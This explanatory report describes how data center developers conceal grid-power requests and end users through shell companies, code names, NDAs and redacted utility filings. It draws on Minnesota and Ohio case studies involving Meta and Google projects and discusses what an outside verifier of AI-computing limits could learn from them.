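# Shell companies, code names and confidentiality rules in data center requests for grid power

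## How a data center asks for power, and who learns its name

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have built data centers for decades, but the new ones are far larger. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, date the change to 2023, when companies began developing facilities that would use hundreds of megawatts (MW), as much power as the city of Cleveland. The developer of such a facility must ask an electric utility for a connection, and engineers must work out whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra demand.

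A customer big enough to need its own study of this kind is called a large load. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy nonprofit RMI, puts the threshold at about 20 MW, the size at which a customer needs a direct link to the high-voltage transmission system, while a Texas statute sets it at 75 MW. A grid request is the customer's application, which gives the site, megawatts and dates, and the queue is the list of pending requests. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) report in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* that the Texas grid operator's queue held more than 410 gigawatts in March 2026, and that nearly 88% of the projects in it were data centers.

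A government or company that had agreed to limit its AI computing would still need electricity for any large cluster it built. Customers often request grid power years ahead, so a request could be an early sign of such a cluster. To use that sign, an outside verifier would have to learn the building's purpose and its end user, the company that will run the computers inside. An outside verifier here means anyone other than the customer, the utility and its regulator who tries to establish what a request is for.

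### From land option to construction

The order of the steps varies by location, and many utilities still improvise. Land usually comes first, because utilities increasingly ask for proof that the applicant controls a site. An applicant can show ownership, a signed lease, or an option, which is a paid right to buy or lease the land later on agreed terms. Dominion Energy, the largest utility in Virginia, requires site control and an engineered site plan before a data center customer can request the letter that authorizes engineering work.

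Kainz (2025) reported for NBC News, in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, that three visitors came to a farm in Mason County, Kentucky, in March 2025 and offered Timothy Grosser, a family doctor, $10 million for 250 acres. One of them represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name it or himself. He asked Grosser to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal certain information. In return, Grosser would have learned a little about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the company's name. He refused. Eighteen of the 20 landowners who received offers signed contracts to sell if the project went ahead. One family learned from neighbors, after signing, that the buyer wanted the land for a data center, and asked for a release. At this stage, then, the sellers know the site and perhaps the purpose, the buyer's agents know the rest,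 and the public learns of the project only if a neighbor talks.

The first inquiry to the utility is much more detailed. According to RMI, it includes the location, the size in megawatts, the voltage and the date when the customer wants power. The local utility then takes the request to the company that owns the transmission lines, which works with the regional grid operator where there is one, so up to three organizations know the site and the megawatts. Their engineers will soon want to know the purpose too, because a building full of AI chips, whose demand swings with the computing work, affects the grid differently from a steel mill. RMI's list does not include the end user's name, and a developer who hasn't found a tenant yet may not have one to give.

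Little of this reaches the public directly. Grid operators publish totals for the queue, and companies announce some projects when it suits them. The Edison Electric Institute (2026), the trade group of investor-owned utilities, keeps a list of announced large loads, which it says covers only a portion of its members' pipelines. Sometimes a utility's own records contain more detail. In Mason County, East Kentucky Power Cooperative records from July 2025 showed that a new customer had asked for upgrades to serve a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, but did not name the customer. Local officials first spoke of a data center at a public meeting in August.

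Three studies follow. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and schedule. A system impact study then simulates power flows across the network with the new load added, and engineers use it to decide what the transmission company must build and who is responsible for it. A facilities study turns those decisions into construction drawings, after which the customer signs an interconnection agreement and usually posts financial security. The process takes several months to several years. During that time, public grid planning files may show a new substation and its in-service date.

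The number of requests can overstate the number of planned facilities. Thomas and Matevosyan note that customers who cannot predict a utility's timeline or costs sometimes file several applications for one facility as a hedge. Martin and Peskoe add that utilities often refuse to give details of individual facilities, saying that a data center's forecast load is proprietary. This secrecy, they write, can lead both utilities and analysts to count one project twice. An outsider who knows only the megawatts and county of each request has no sure way to identify duplicates.

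At the zoning stage, local government planners learn the site and almost always the purpose, and some learn the end user's name under an NDA. Residents should be able to find out at this step because councils vote in public, but the papers for the vote can be uninformative. Wisconsin Watch reported that the city council in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, voted 12–0 in July 2024 for a predevelopment agreement with a company named Degas LLC, and that neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data center. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, the council amended an ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers, two months after the city had signed an NDA and more than a year before it announced the project. Hermantown and Rosemount, Minnesota, also made planning decisions for projects that the public knew only by code names.

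The next step is the contract for the power itself, called an electric service agreement. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Electric Service Agreements* defines it as a contract between a regulated utility and a large customer that sets out what service the customer needs and how the utility will provide it. In many states, the utility commission, the state body that regulates electric rates, must approve the agreement. In Minnesota, the utility files the agreement, the public comments, and the commissioners approve, modify or reject it at an open meeting. The commission and its staff can see the whole filing, but the public version may omit the customer's expected demand, the construction costs, the construction timeline and any special rate, because Minnesota law can treat each of these as a trade secret. Intervenors, the parties a commission admits to a case, can often read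 the hidden parts if they sign an NDA of their own. Martin and Peskoe cite a Mississippi law that removed the regulators' authority to review contracts between a utility and a data center.

A commission's knowledge is also limited because it regulates the utility, while the end user is only the utility's customer or that customer's tenant. Eberle and Kadoch (2026), in *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads*, warn that compelling information from data center companies themselves may require new legislation.

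If the project needs new transmission lines, the utility may have to ask the commission for permission to build those too. The public records of these cases are often quite detailed except for the customer's name. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) on a line and substation in Stafford County gives the place, the voltage and the reason for the work, which is to serve "a data center customer". In a Chesterfield County case, the same commission called the applicants for power "data center Customers A and B".

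A new data center takes roughly two to three years from planning to completion. Once construction starts, anyone driving past can tell where it is and what it is for. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers talk to residents, called a data center under construction the "worst kept secret ever" because the workers tell the whole town (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Even then, the end user may not confirm its role. Meta, the owner of Facebook, confirmed its role in Beaver Dam only in December 2025, two years after the NDA and eight months after a news report named it as the likely company.

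### What each layer hides, and whom it binds

People speak of data center secrecy as one thing, but it has at least six layers, and they rest on different rules.

| Layer | What it hides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | The owner behind a landholder or applicant | Nobody |
| Code name | The company, and often the purpose | Nobody by itself |
| NDA | Whatever the contract covers, up to the project's existence | The people and bodies that signed |
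| Customer-information rules | Account and usage data; in some states much more | The utility |
| Trade-secret redaction | Load, costs, dates and prices in a filing | Those who hold the full version |
| Grid-security rules | Engineering detail of lines and substations | Those who hold the protected files |

A shell company, usually a limited-liability company (LLC), holds land or signs applications so that its owner's name does not appear. Quartz reports that in Arkansas, two Delaware companies under the same manager, Willowbend Capital LLC and Forgelight Ventures LLC, fronted for projects that turned out to be Google's. Willowbend filed the permit applications. In Delaware and Nevada, a founder can set up such a company without naming its owners or directors. A 2021 US law would have required companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the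 Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau dropped the requirement for US companies. Finding the owner therefore takes investigation, as it did in Ohio and Louisiana, but anyone who identifies the owner may publish the name, because a shell company puts nobody under a duty of silence.

A code name is weaker still. Officials use a label such as "Project Lightning" in agendas and emails instead of naming the company or the project's purpose. The main effect is that a resident who searches the minutes for "data center" finds nothing.

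The NDA is binding, and it sometimes restricts more people than the signers expected. When one department head in North Mankato, Minnesota, signed for the city, nobody else in its government could talk about much of the plan either. Matt Heinz, an elected supervisor in Pima County, Arizona, learned that he was covered by an NDA when a developer's spokesperson called to complain of a breach. The same agreement kept the county from briefing the city of Tucson until late in the process, although Tucson's leaders said that their city's utilities would have had to supply the project. The other party to an NDA may be a shell company. Beaver Dam's development corporation signed a contract with Balloonist LLC in December 2023 that barred it from disclosing even "the existence of the project". Menomonie signed with Balloonist two months later. Anyone with both contracts could have linked the two sites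 long before either city said anything.

An NDA is a private contract, so it cannot by itself release a city from its duties under a public records law. Kainz found that many NDAs require officials to limit disclosure as far as the law allows, and to warn the company of a records request so that it has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". One in West Memphis, Arkansas, obliged the city to assert every available exemption. Officials can often choose whether to invoke an exemption, and such a clause removes that choice in advance. Some requests succeed despite an NDA. NBC News obtained a one-page Pima County memo naming Amazon Web Services as the company behind the project there. In Mason County, requests from a resident and from NBC News both failed, including on appeal, because Kentucky's records law itself exempts records about a prospective business location if no one has yet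 publicly disclosed the company's interest in it.

Utilities' duties to protect customer information vary widely by state. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Customer safeguards and information* restricts the release of account numbers, social security numbers and detailed residential usage, and lets customers keep their details off lists that go to competing suppliers. It does not expressly ban revealing how many megawatts a prospective industrial customer has requested, and it does not limit the commission's access to utility records. The Washington Administrative Code's *Protection and disclosure of customer information* is much broader and requires a utility to safeguard all customer information. The Utah Administrative Code lets large utilities release usage data without consent if they combine several customers' data so that no one can identify any of them, but this is of little use for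 learning about the only data center in a county. Public records laws apply directly to publicly owned utilities. In California, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Public utility records*, these utilities need not disclose customers' names or usage unless the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the interest in secrecy.

Redaction means blacking out part of a filing in its public version. The utility proposes it and the commission can refuse, though refusals seem to be uncommon. Martin and Peskoe, both open critics of the utilities, reviewed 40 commission proceedings on special contracts with data centers. They concluded that commissions grant confidentiality "reflexively", which deters other parties from taking part and leaves the utility's evidence unchallenged. In August 2026, for example, Alabama Power told its regulator that its data center contracts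 protect other customers. It said the contracts run for more than a decade and set a minimum bill of at least 80% of reserved capacity. According to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Alabama Power promises data center protections*, the company had redacted every key term in the contracts that the public would need to check the claim.

The last layer of confidentiality protects the grid rather than the customer. Technical details that could help an attacker fall under a federal category called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), and those who hold this information release it only under certain conditions.

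### How common the practice is

No one has a national count of these arrangements. Kainz reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states for NBC News and found that in a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials in different counties said the agreements barred them from informing their constituents. NBC did not give the exact number of proposals in that majority, and the proposals were not a random sample.

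The Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025) is more systematic but covers only one state. Its reporters asked every Minnesota city with a known data center proposal whether anyone in its government had ever signed an NDA. Only four of the 12 cities never had. Two counties and at least one state agency and one school district had also signed NDAs.

Counts from other states also suggest that NDAs are common. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found them in 25 of 31 Virginia cases (Kainz describes the cases as localities, other reports as projects). Bonds considers that an underestimate, because some agreements may not count as records that a locality must keep or release. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs for four of Wisconsin's seven major projects. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*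 (2026) reports that records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials since early 2024, though these covered business projects of various kinds. All of these counts start from proposals or contracts that were already public, so they leave out projects that are still entirely secret, and the true rate of secrecy at any given moment is probably higher.

### Why developers want secrecy, and what critics answer

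The oldest reason for secrecy is the price of land. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in central Florida at an average of $182 an acre, and prices nearby rose more than tenfold once sellers knew who was buying. Quartz also cites farmland in central Ohio that went from $30,000 to more than $150,000 an acre, but that increase came with rezoning for data centers, so it is weak evidence that a famous buyer's name raises prices. Land prices are a good reason for secrecy while the buyer is still assembling parcels. Once the options are signed, the price is fixed, and secrecy about the zoning vote or the power contract needs another justification.

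The industry stresses competition as its reason for secrecy. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition says that no company making a strategic investment wants rivals to know where it is going or how fast. A rival could learn both from a project's site, megawatts and energization date. McDonald adds that an NDA keeps nearby towns competing for the project from learning which properties the developer is considering. Critics object that a developer negotiating with several counties knows every offer, while each county knows only its own. Annie Harala, who chairs the board of St. Louis County in Minnesota, signed an NDA for the Hermantown project and now says that such agreements set counties against each other.

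Officials also keep quiet because many proposals fail early, and they would rather not start a fight over a building that may never exist. Braun would tell the public once a proposal is ready for elected officials to consider. Beaver Dam did not meet that standard. Its council had approved the predevelopment agreement and created a special tax district for the site before anyone announced a potential data center in February 2025.

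Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, gives securities law as the main reason for NDAs. The company's shares trade publicly, so news of a planned campus can move the price, and Cummins told NPR that an NDA protects local officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules. He concedes that NDAs feel "sneaky" to people. The concern about insider trading explains silence before an announcement, but it fits less well with events in Boyce, Louisiana, where the state announced the company's 300 MW project in May 2026 and officials said at a town hall in June that they would not release the environmental study.

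The security argument for confidentiality is narrower than the others. It is strongest for diagrams that would show an attacker which equipment to target, and it does not obviously justify withholding a tenant's name.

Local officials have their own reason to sign NDAs, because otherwise they would learn nothing. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that NDAs make companies willing to bring more people into the conversation. But Chaska, Minnesota, refused an NDA from the developer CloudHQ because it believes such contracts conflict with the state's records law. CloudHQ kept talking, and its project has preliminary approval. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the agreements online, including those on power use. These two cases show that a project can move forward without an NDA, though other towns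 may have lost projects by refusing one.

Developers can also lose a project because of secrecy. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the mayor pleaded for months for permission to share details of "Project Cumulus", and the developers refused. Residents organized, the backers withdrew, and the city banned data center construction for a year. Tucson's council rejected the Pima County project after similar opposition from residents. They also had other complaints, mainly about water and power, so it is hard to say how much of the opposition was due to secrecy.

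Some of the largest builders have since said they would stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. But Microsoft still uses NDAs when it buys land from private owners, OpenAI keeps protections for confidential business information, and the pledges do not always cover agreements that a company's partners or contractors sign. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin, for example, still has two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

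## Minnesota: two projects planned before the public knew what they were

Minnesota had no large data centers operating in 2025, but developers were considering more than a dozen. Records are unusually complete for two of the projects, in Rosemount and Hermantown, because journalists and campaigners obtained officials' emails. Both cities made early planning decisions about a building without telling residents what it was for.

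### Project Bigfoot in Rosemount

The Rosemount site was 280 acres of a former gunpowder works that belonged to the University of Minnesota. Kaszuba's *How Meta wanted – and got – secrecy for its Rosemount project*, written for the open-government nonprofit Public Record Media, reconstructs the negotiations from hundreds of documents. In June 2021 a Meta representative emailed a draft NDA to an executive at Xcel Energy, the local utility, and asked that the city review it. Xcel appears to have acted as a go-between. It was dealing with Meta more than two years before the public heard Meta's name.

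On July 1, 2022, the city signed a one-page confidentiality agreement with Jimnist LLC, Meta's shell company. The agreement covered both "the existence of the project" and "the entity/company behind the project". Jimnist had asked for a five-year term, but the city negotiated it down to two. The final agreement also required the city to comply with requests under Minnesota's public records law.

The project, known as "Project Bigfoot", reached the planning commission in December 2022, at a public hearing that lasted six minutes. The only speaker was a consultant for the applicant, who told the commissioners that the applicant "was still confidential". City staff had given the commission's chair talking points that described a "high-tech campus" for a Fortune 500 company. The commissioners approved the master development plan unanimously. When the plan came to the city council in March 2023,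 one member asked whether it was unusual to approve it without knowing the specific project. The community development director agreed that it was, and said that developers often sign NDAs until they are sure of going ahead. The Minnesota Star Tribune found that the city approved the plan and a rezoning without publicly saying they were for a data center.

The secrecy ended because the seller was a public university, whose regents had to vote on the sale. The papers for their meeting, which included the price and the name of the buyer's parent company, were due out at noon on September 1, 2023. In early August, a university official had warned Meta's representative of that date. The representative signed his emails "Ken Confidential", which the university knew was an alias.

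According to FOX 9's *Facebook parent company plans to build $700M data center in Rosemount*, Xcel named Meta at about the same time, in a filing with the state utility commission the week before the regents met. The utility had kept the name out of its filings since the previous year, so for about a year the public could find official documents about the project's power supply but could not learn from them who the customer was.

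The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission approved the power contracts on October 12, 2023. Its *Public Utilities Commission approves service agreements for Meta's data center* (2023) lists the customer as Amber Kestral, LLC, a Meta affiliate. Meta had used one company for the land and another for the electricity, so someone who searched the utility filings for the landowner's name would probably have missed the contract. But a shell company is much less useful once someone has identified its owner. Jimnist bought more land across the road during 2025, and residents identified the buyer as Meta in *Neighborhood Update* (2026), a set of slides about a possible second data center.

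The last local approvals came after Meta's name was public. Twin Cities Business' *Meta Picks Rosemount for $800M Data Center* reports that the city still called the project only "Project Bigfoot" at an open house that November. Dozens of residents objected to the site and building plans, but the council approved them in December.

### Project Loon in Hermantown

Hermantown is a city of about 10,000 people on the edge of Duluth. In September 2024 its administrator, John Mulder, emailed colleagues about a "Data center next to MN Power substation", referring to the local utility, Minnesota Power. He described a billion-dollar investment and more than 50 full-time jobs. Over the following months, officials and contractors worked on the site's water supply. In January 2025 Braun Intertec, a consultant working with the city, wrote to officials that a construction firm "intends to build a large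 data center complex" on 200 acres.

Residents heard none of this, even while the construction firm, Mortenson, was making offers for homes near the site. The city, St. Louis County and the regional sanitary district had signed NDAs with Mortenson. During 2025 the city changed its long-term land-use plan for the area and rezoned land there owned by Minnesota Power. Officials called the development "Project Loon" or a "communication services facility", and turned away residents who asked whether it was a data center.

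On September 23, the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Northeastern Minnesota mystery project identified as data center* (2025) confirmed that the project was a data center, quoting the Braun Intertec letter. Harmony Group LLC's formal application, which became public in mid-October, described four buildings of 300,000 square feet each. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *50-foot-tall buildings, noise levels among details revealed in new filings* (2025) reported that Harmony Group could at that point be traced only to a corporate services group based in Delaware. The city would say only that a "Fortune 50" company was behind the plan.

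The council rezoned the land for the project that month, after dozens of people objected at a meeting. By then residents knew the building was a data center, but not whose it was or how much power it would use.

### How the records request worked

The Minnesota Government Data Practices Act lets public bodies withhold trade secrets that meet a multi-part test. Kaszuba argues that neither a company's identity nor the existence of a project can pass this test. If Kaszuba is right, Rosemount promised Jimnist more secrecy than the law allowed, and someone who asked for the right document in 2022 might have learned Meta's name. Hermantown's economic development director, Chad Ronchetti, says the city followed transparency laws while giving the developer time to study the site.

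The public could get the Braun Intertec letter because the city had a copy in its files, which Mortenson's NDA did not exempt from the records law. The newspaper obtained it through its own records request. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA), a nonprofit that has sued several cities over data centers, made further requests and passed what it received to news outlets. Those records included Mortenson's first cost estimate, which started at $1 billion and could exceed $2 billion, and the early discussions about water.

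Reporters could not learn the company's name or the electricity demand from either set of records. The city would not say whether it knew the name. A records request can produce only written records that a public body holds, so it is unlikely to reveal a tenant's name that the developer never gave the city in writing. A requester also has to know where to ask. In Hermantown, the offers for homes and the zoning changes gave residents a reason to be suspicious, but a project on land with few neighbors might not attract any requests.

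### What the environmental review and the lawsuits added

The city published an environmental review of a 400-acre study area, called an Alternative Urban Areawide Review, in September 2025, shortly before the newspaper's report. The review, some 400 pages long, estimated that the site would use 50,000 gallons of water a day and need three miles of new water and sewer lines, but it did not identify the project as a data center. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency had complained that a draft was not detailed enough to evaluate the environmental effects, and the city responded by adding a site plan. MCEA and a local conservation group wrote that the project was so poorly defined that the review did not analyze many of its likely effects on noise, air quality and the electricity grid. People rarely mention that secrecy also hinders expert reviewers, who cannot estimate a project's load on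 the grid from a description like "communication services facility".

A second review followed in 2026, after the project's purpose had become public. The agency again asked for an account of the other sites the developer had considered. Officials replied in the City of Hermantown's *Draft AUAR Comment Responses* (2026) that this site took priority because it was close to existing power infrastructure. That fits Mulder's first email, which described the project's location by its substation.

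The lawsuits have so far produced only allegations. MCEA and a residents' group, Stop the Hermantown Data Center, sued over the quality of the environmental review. In April 2026 the residents' group sued again. According to MPR News' *Duluth News* (2026), the group claims that the city improperly changed its land-use plan and zoning and broke the state's open meeting law by closing three meetings to the public while officials worked with the developer.

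On October 26, 2026, opponents of the project chanted in the council chamber for two hours, and the council postponed its votes. Four days later, it unanimously approved the six measures the project needed (MPR News, *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting*, 2026). Three lawsuits were still outstanding.

### Who named Google, and what the power contract adds

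Google announced on March 3, 2026, that it was behind the Hermantown project, and Minnesota Power announced the same day that the two companies had agreed on a power supply. MPR News' *Tech giant Google is behind controversial data center proposal in Hermantown* (2026) notes that Google did not reveal how much electricity the data center would use. The companies had signed their electric service agreement on February 25. One of the utility's rate rules requires it to file such a contract within 30 days of signing, so both companies knew that some version of it would be public before the end of March. This may be why Google made its announcement when it did, although the Rosemount case shows that a filing does not always name the customer.

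Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026), dated March 26, confirmed Google's role, which was already public. It also put on record that Harmony Group is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's published list of possible trade secrets does not mention the customer's name, the site or the building's purpose, and Minnesota Power disclosed all three. The redactions closely follow the four items on the list.

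| Item on the commission's list | What the public version gives | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | Planning scenarios with 500 to 1,500 MW of growth; a minimum bill based on 80% of the contracted capacity | The contracted capacity and the chart of growing demand |
| Construction costs | Google's duty to pay for all network upgrades | Parts of the construction agreement |
| Construction timelines | The signing date and the 15-year initial term | Several dates tied to the start and growth of service |
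| Special rates | Standard large-power rates, with a discount on the demand charge that falls from 30% to 5% over five years | The fees for ending the contract or reducing capacity |

Minnesota Power says it withheld the data because the information is commercially valuable, both companies keep it secret, and competitors and vendors would gain an advantage from it. It also withheld three diagrams of its transmission system under the federal grid-security rules and said the diagrams were irrelevant to the petition.

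A reader can still estimate the size of the load. Minnesota Power matched Google's expected demand to one of the growth scenarios in its 2025 resource plan and wrote that demand would reach a redacted level in the early 2030s. Those scenarios ranged from 500 to 1,500 MW, so the load is probably at least 500 MW, which is large for a utility that can generate about 2,000 MW in total. But the top of the range is three times the bottom, which makes it hard to judge how many computers the site could run. The resource plan dates from March 2025, six months before the public learned what Project Loon was. It was an early sign that the utility expected a large new load, but it didn't show what the load was or where it would be.

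The redactions are also inconsistent. The contract's minimum billing level is blacked out, but the petition's summary of the same clause gives it as 10,000 kilowatts. The contract also redacts a deadline for Google to satisfy or waive its conditions, which the summary lists as December 31, 2027. The clause on load forecasting is blank in the contract, but the summary includes its requirement that Google give the utility a confidential forecast of its monthly peak demand for the next five years and update it annually. These details are minor, but they suggest that it is worth comparing all the parts of a redacted filing.

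The forecast would be valuable to an outside verifier. The contract's confidentiality clause permits disclosure where the law requires it and to "appropriate governmental authorities". An inspector with legal powers could therefore probably obtain the forecast without either company breaking the contract, but a journalist could not.

The public papers are much vaguer about how the computers will be used. Minnesota Power writes in the petition that the data center will support services such as Search, YouTube and Maps. The contract describes the site as "large communication services buildings", nearly the same phrase the city had used to avoid saying "data center". It also allows Harmony Group to lease space to third parties and pass on the cost of their electricity. So even though the customer's name is public, another company could end up using some of the computers. The papers also do not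 show whether any of the computers will train AI models.

The commission's review is not designed to answer that question. In its *Notice of Comment Period* (2026), the commission asked whether the contract is in the public interest, whether its rates are available to other large customers and whether it protects low-income people, and invited comments on any other concern. The state's Department of Commerce asked for $250,000 to hire experts to work on this contract and a second Google contract, for a data center in Pine Island. The experts would trace the costs and revenues of connecting these customers, according to the commission's *Notice of Objection Period* (2026). The final deadline for comments on the Hermantown contract was August 28, 2026, after which the commissioners were to decide.

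### Whether the projects needed secrecy

Many local officials believe they would get no data centers without NDAs. Pine Island's administrator, Elizabeth Howard, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the developer there "simply was unable to discuss potential end-user details" without one. But Chaska, which has an informal policy against NDAs for any kind of project, refused to sign one, and its developer, CloudHQ, still plans a 1.5-million-square-foot data center there.

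Chaska's experience is stronger evidence against the general claim than against Howard's. CloudHQ was willing to be known as the developer, but a future tenant might not be as open. Other Minnesota projects suggest that companies have more choice than officials assume. Microsoft signed an NDA with the city of Becker but bought land there under its own name. Geronimo Power, which has proposed a very large data center in southwestern Minnesota, does not ask local governments for NDAs, partly because its chief executive saw how badly people reacted to them in the wind industry. Signing an NDA does not guarantee a project either. Becker and Sherburne County signed agreements in 2018 to attract a Google data center that never came.

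Both secret projects won their final local approvals after the company's name was public, despite organized or vocal opposition, so disclosure at that stage did not stop either project. It might have done more damage earlier, while Meta was still comparing several sites. The companies' case for confidentiality is strongest for that period, but residents were uninformed for longer than that.

State Senator Erin Maye Quade, a Democrat who represents most of Rosemount, introduced a ban on NDAs between local governments and data center developers late in the 2025 session. It failed in the Senate on a 32–32 tie, with three Republicans in favor and five Democrats against. Opponents argued that a ban would drive companies to other states. Bill Lieske, a Republican with the Meta site in his district, dislikes government NDAs but voted no because he wanted a ban that did not single out one industry.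 Grant Hauschild, a Democrat from Hermantown, also voted no, in part because no committee had fully vetted the bill. He said he "did not know the details" of the Hermantown project. The city had not yet disclosed the NDA or the data center, so his constituents had no reason to lobby him.

The legislature did pass a law in June 2025 that sets conditions for utilities' contracts with data centers of 100 MW or more. Each large data center must pay the state an annual fee that depends on its size, and the law makes the amount nonpublic, presumably because anyone who knew it could work out the data center's demand. In March 2026, the public television program *Almanac* reported growing support in both parties for greater transparency about deals like Hermantown's, according to the news page of Stop the Hermantown Data Center.

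## Ohio and Louisiana: finding who stands behind the applicant

People in Rosemount learned who owned Jimnist LLC because the seller, a public university, had to publish the buyer's name. In Piqua, a city in western Ohio, reporters had to identify the owner from company records.

In November 2025 the Piqua City Commission used an emergency resolution to speed up approval of "Project Klondike", a $1 billion data center on about 600 acres, and granted it a tax abatement. The City of Piqua's slides from the same month, *Piqua I-75 Exit 78 Business and Industrial Park* (2025), describe the area as a park for research, technology and advanced manufacturing, and mark an existing 138-kilovolt substation. The developer was J5 LLC, but officials confirmed at the commission meeting that the city had signed an NDA that barred them from naming J5's owner.

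### How reporters traced J5 LLC

A company formed in one state must usually register in any other state where it does business. Each state has its own forms, so a company that revealed almost nothing when it was founded may have to reveal more when it registers elsewhere. J5 is a Delaware company that also registered in Ohio and Nevada.

Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*, published in April 2026, identified Meta as J5's owner through J5's annual filing in Nevada. The filing gave J5's address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters, and listed David Kling as its manager. In a 2021 securities filing, Facebook listed Kling as its vice president, deputy general counsel and secretary.

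This is strong evidence, because outsiders don't normally register companies at Meta's headquarters. The address of Hermantown's Harmony Group revealed much less because it belonged to a corporate services firm, and many unrelated companies can share such an address. The manager's name also points to Meta. But the Nevada record may be several years old, and J5 could in principle have changed hands since.

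The other link is much weaker. Pamela Gregorski, a senior manager at Corporation Service Company in Delaware, signed J5's registrations in both Ohio and Nevada. Hunterbrook searched OpenCorporates, a database of company records, and found 78 companies that listed her as an officer. Six of them, including J5, had ties to data center projects, and four of those six were confirmed Meta companies: Wurldwide LLC in Texas, Orla LLC in Indiana, and Pelican Leap LLC and Laidley LLC in Louisiana.

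Gregorski's employer forms companies for paying clients, so her signature doesn't identify the client. Still, all four of the data center companies with a known owner belonged to Meta. If she had done this work for several technology firms, at least one of the four would probably have belonged to another firm. But four is a small sample, and relying on the pattern would be risky for the sixth company, Hatchbo LLC. In February 2026, Hatchbo agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment for ten years from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which described it in a securities filing as an affiliate of an "investment grade, global technology company". Nobody has confirmed that this company is Meta. Hatchbo registered in Arkansas the same month but appeared not to have applied for any data center permits there. A customer with that much generating equipment might not need a large grid connection, so the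 rental contract could be an earlier sign of a project than any grid request.

Hunterbrook Media said that its investment affiliate, Hunterbrook Capital, held no positions related to the article when it came out, but that this could change at any time. A fund can profit from what its newsroom publishes, so readers have reason to be careful with Hunterbrook's interpretations, such as its description of Gregorski as one of Meta's "go-to experts". The main evidence on J5 requires much less trust, because Hunterbrook reproduced the filing and credited it to Nevada's secretary of state, where others can look it up. Other sources support parts of the pattern. Entergy, the utility that serves Laidley, has told Louisiana's regulator that Meta set up Laidley, and Texas reporters have independently linked Wurldwide to Meta.

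Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment. Even after the article, the local television station WHIO reported that it did not know the company's name because of the NDA. In August 2026 the city named Meta, announcing that the company had pledged $8 million for fire trucks, police cars and other emergency equipment. WHIO reported the announcement and the commission's approval of an agreement with the utility AES Ohio to supply the site's power. Hunterbrook's article had correctly identified Meta about four months before the city did, but five months after the commissioners granted the tax abatement. Anyone who searched Nevada's records before the vote could probably have found the same filing.

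### The weaker case for DB Stu LLC

Mount Orab is a village in southwestern Ohio with an industrial "mega-site" of more than 1,000 acres. DB Stu LLC bought the land around the beginning of 2025. Here too, the public did not know the purpose, and residents spent the following winter asking council members whether the buyer wanted to build a data center.

The Brown County Press' *Purchase and sale agreement on Mt. Orab mega site lists data center* reports that the contract, marked confidential but obtained through a public records request, gave the buyer's intended use as "a data center and related improvements". The deeds listed DB Stu's address for tax bills as care of Vorys, Sater, Seymour and Pease, a Columbus law firm, according to the newspaper's *Mt. Orab council member takes steps to stop possible data center construction*. Vorys had also worked for Vantage Data Centers on a campus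 near Columbus, so the address is consistent with a data center but does not identify a particular company.

Hunterbrook links DB Stu to Meta in four ways. First, Gregorski incorporated it. Second, she did so on the same day that Balloonist LLC was formed. Balloonist is the Meta subsidiary that signed the NDAs in Beaver Dam and Menomonie, Wisconsin. Third, DB Stu's Ohio filings list Toreak Acquisition Corp., a Delaware company that also appears in the papers of several Meta data center companies, including Laidley and Pelican Leap. Fourth, the NDA that a Mount Orab council member signed is almost identical to the one that J5 apparently gave a Piqua official.

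These clues are less independent than they look. A large corporate services firm may form companies for several clients on the same day. Toreak would be the best evidence if it worked only for Meta, but Hunterbrook does not establish that. If the services firm routinely uses Toreak for its clients, then Gregorski's signature, the shared date and Toreak's name together show only that DB Stu and Meta's companies used the same provider.

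The matching NDAs are a separate kind of evidence, though lawyers often reuse contracts. A local television station published DB Stu's agreement, while the copy of J5's came from a Facebook post. If that copy is genuine, the match became more significant in August, once Piqua had named Meta, because it links DB Stu's agreement to one from a known Meta project. Meta is probably behind DB Stu, but this is an inference, and neither the company nor the village had confirmed it when Hunterbrook published.

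The NDAs limited what village officials could tell residents. In a statement on February 17, 2026, the Village of Mount Orab (2026) said that five council members were new and that most of the council had "only recently learned details of the proposed project". The village hoped the company would let it share more, but called the lack of information "out of our control". One member, Eric Lang, had signed an NDA after taking office and then rescinded it. He proposed a 180-day pause on data center permits and argued that if the project was not a data center, the vote should be easy. The area's state representative responded to the controversy with a bill to ban such agreements.

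The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, the state's electricity regulator, told local newspapers that it was not aware of any requests for power for the site. Someone may still have made one, because a request would have gone to the utility, probably Duke Energy, which had not yet replied to the newspapers.

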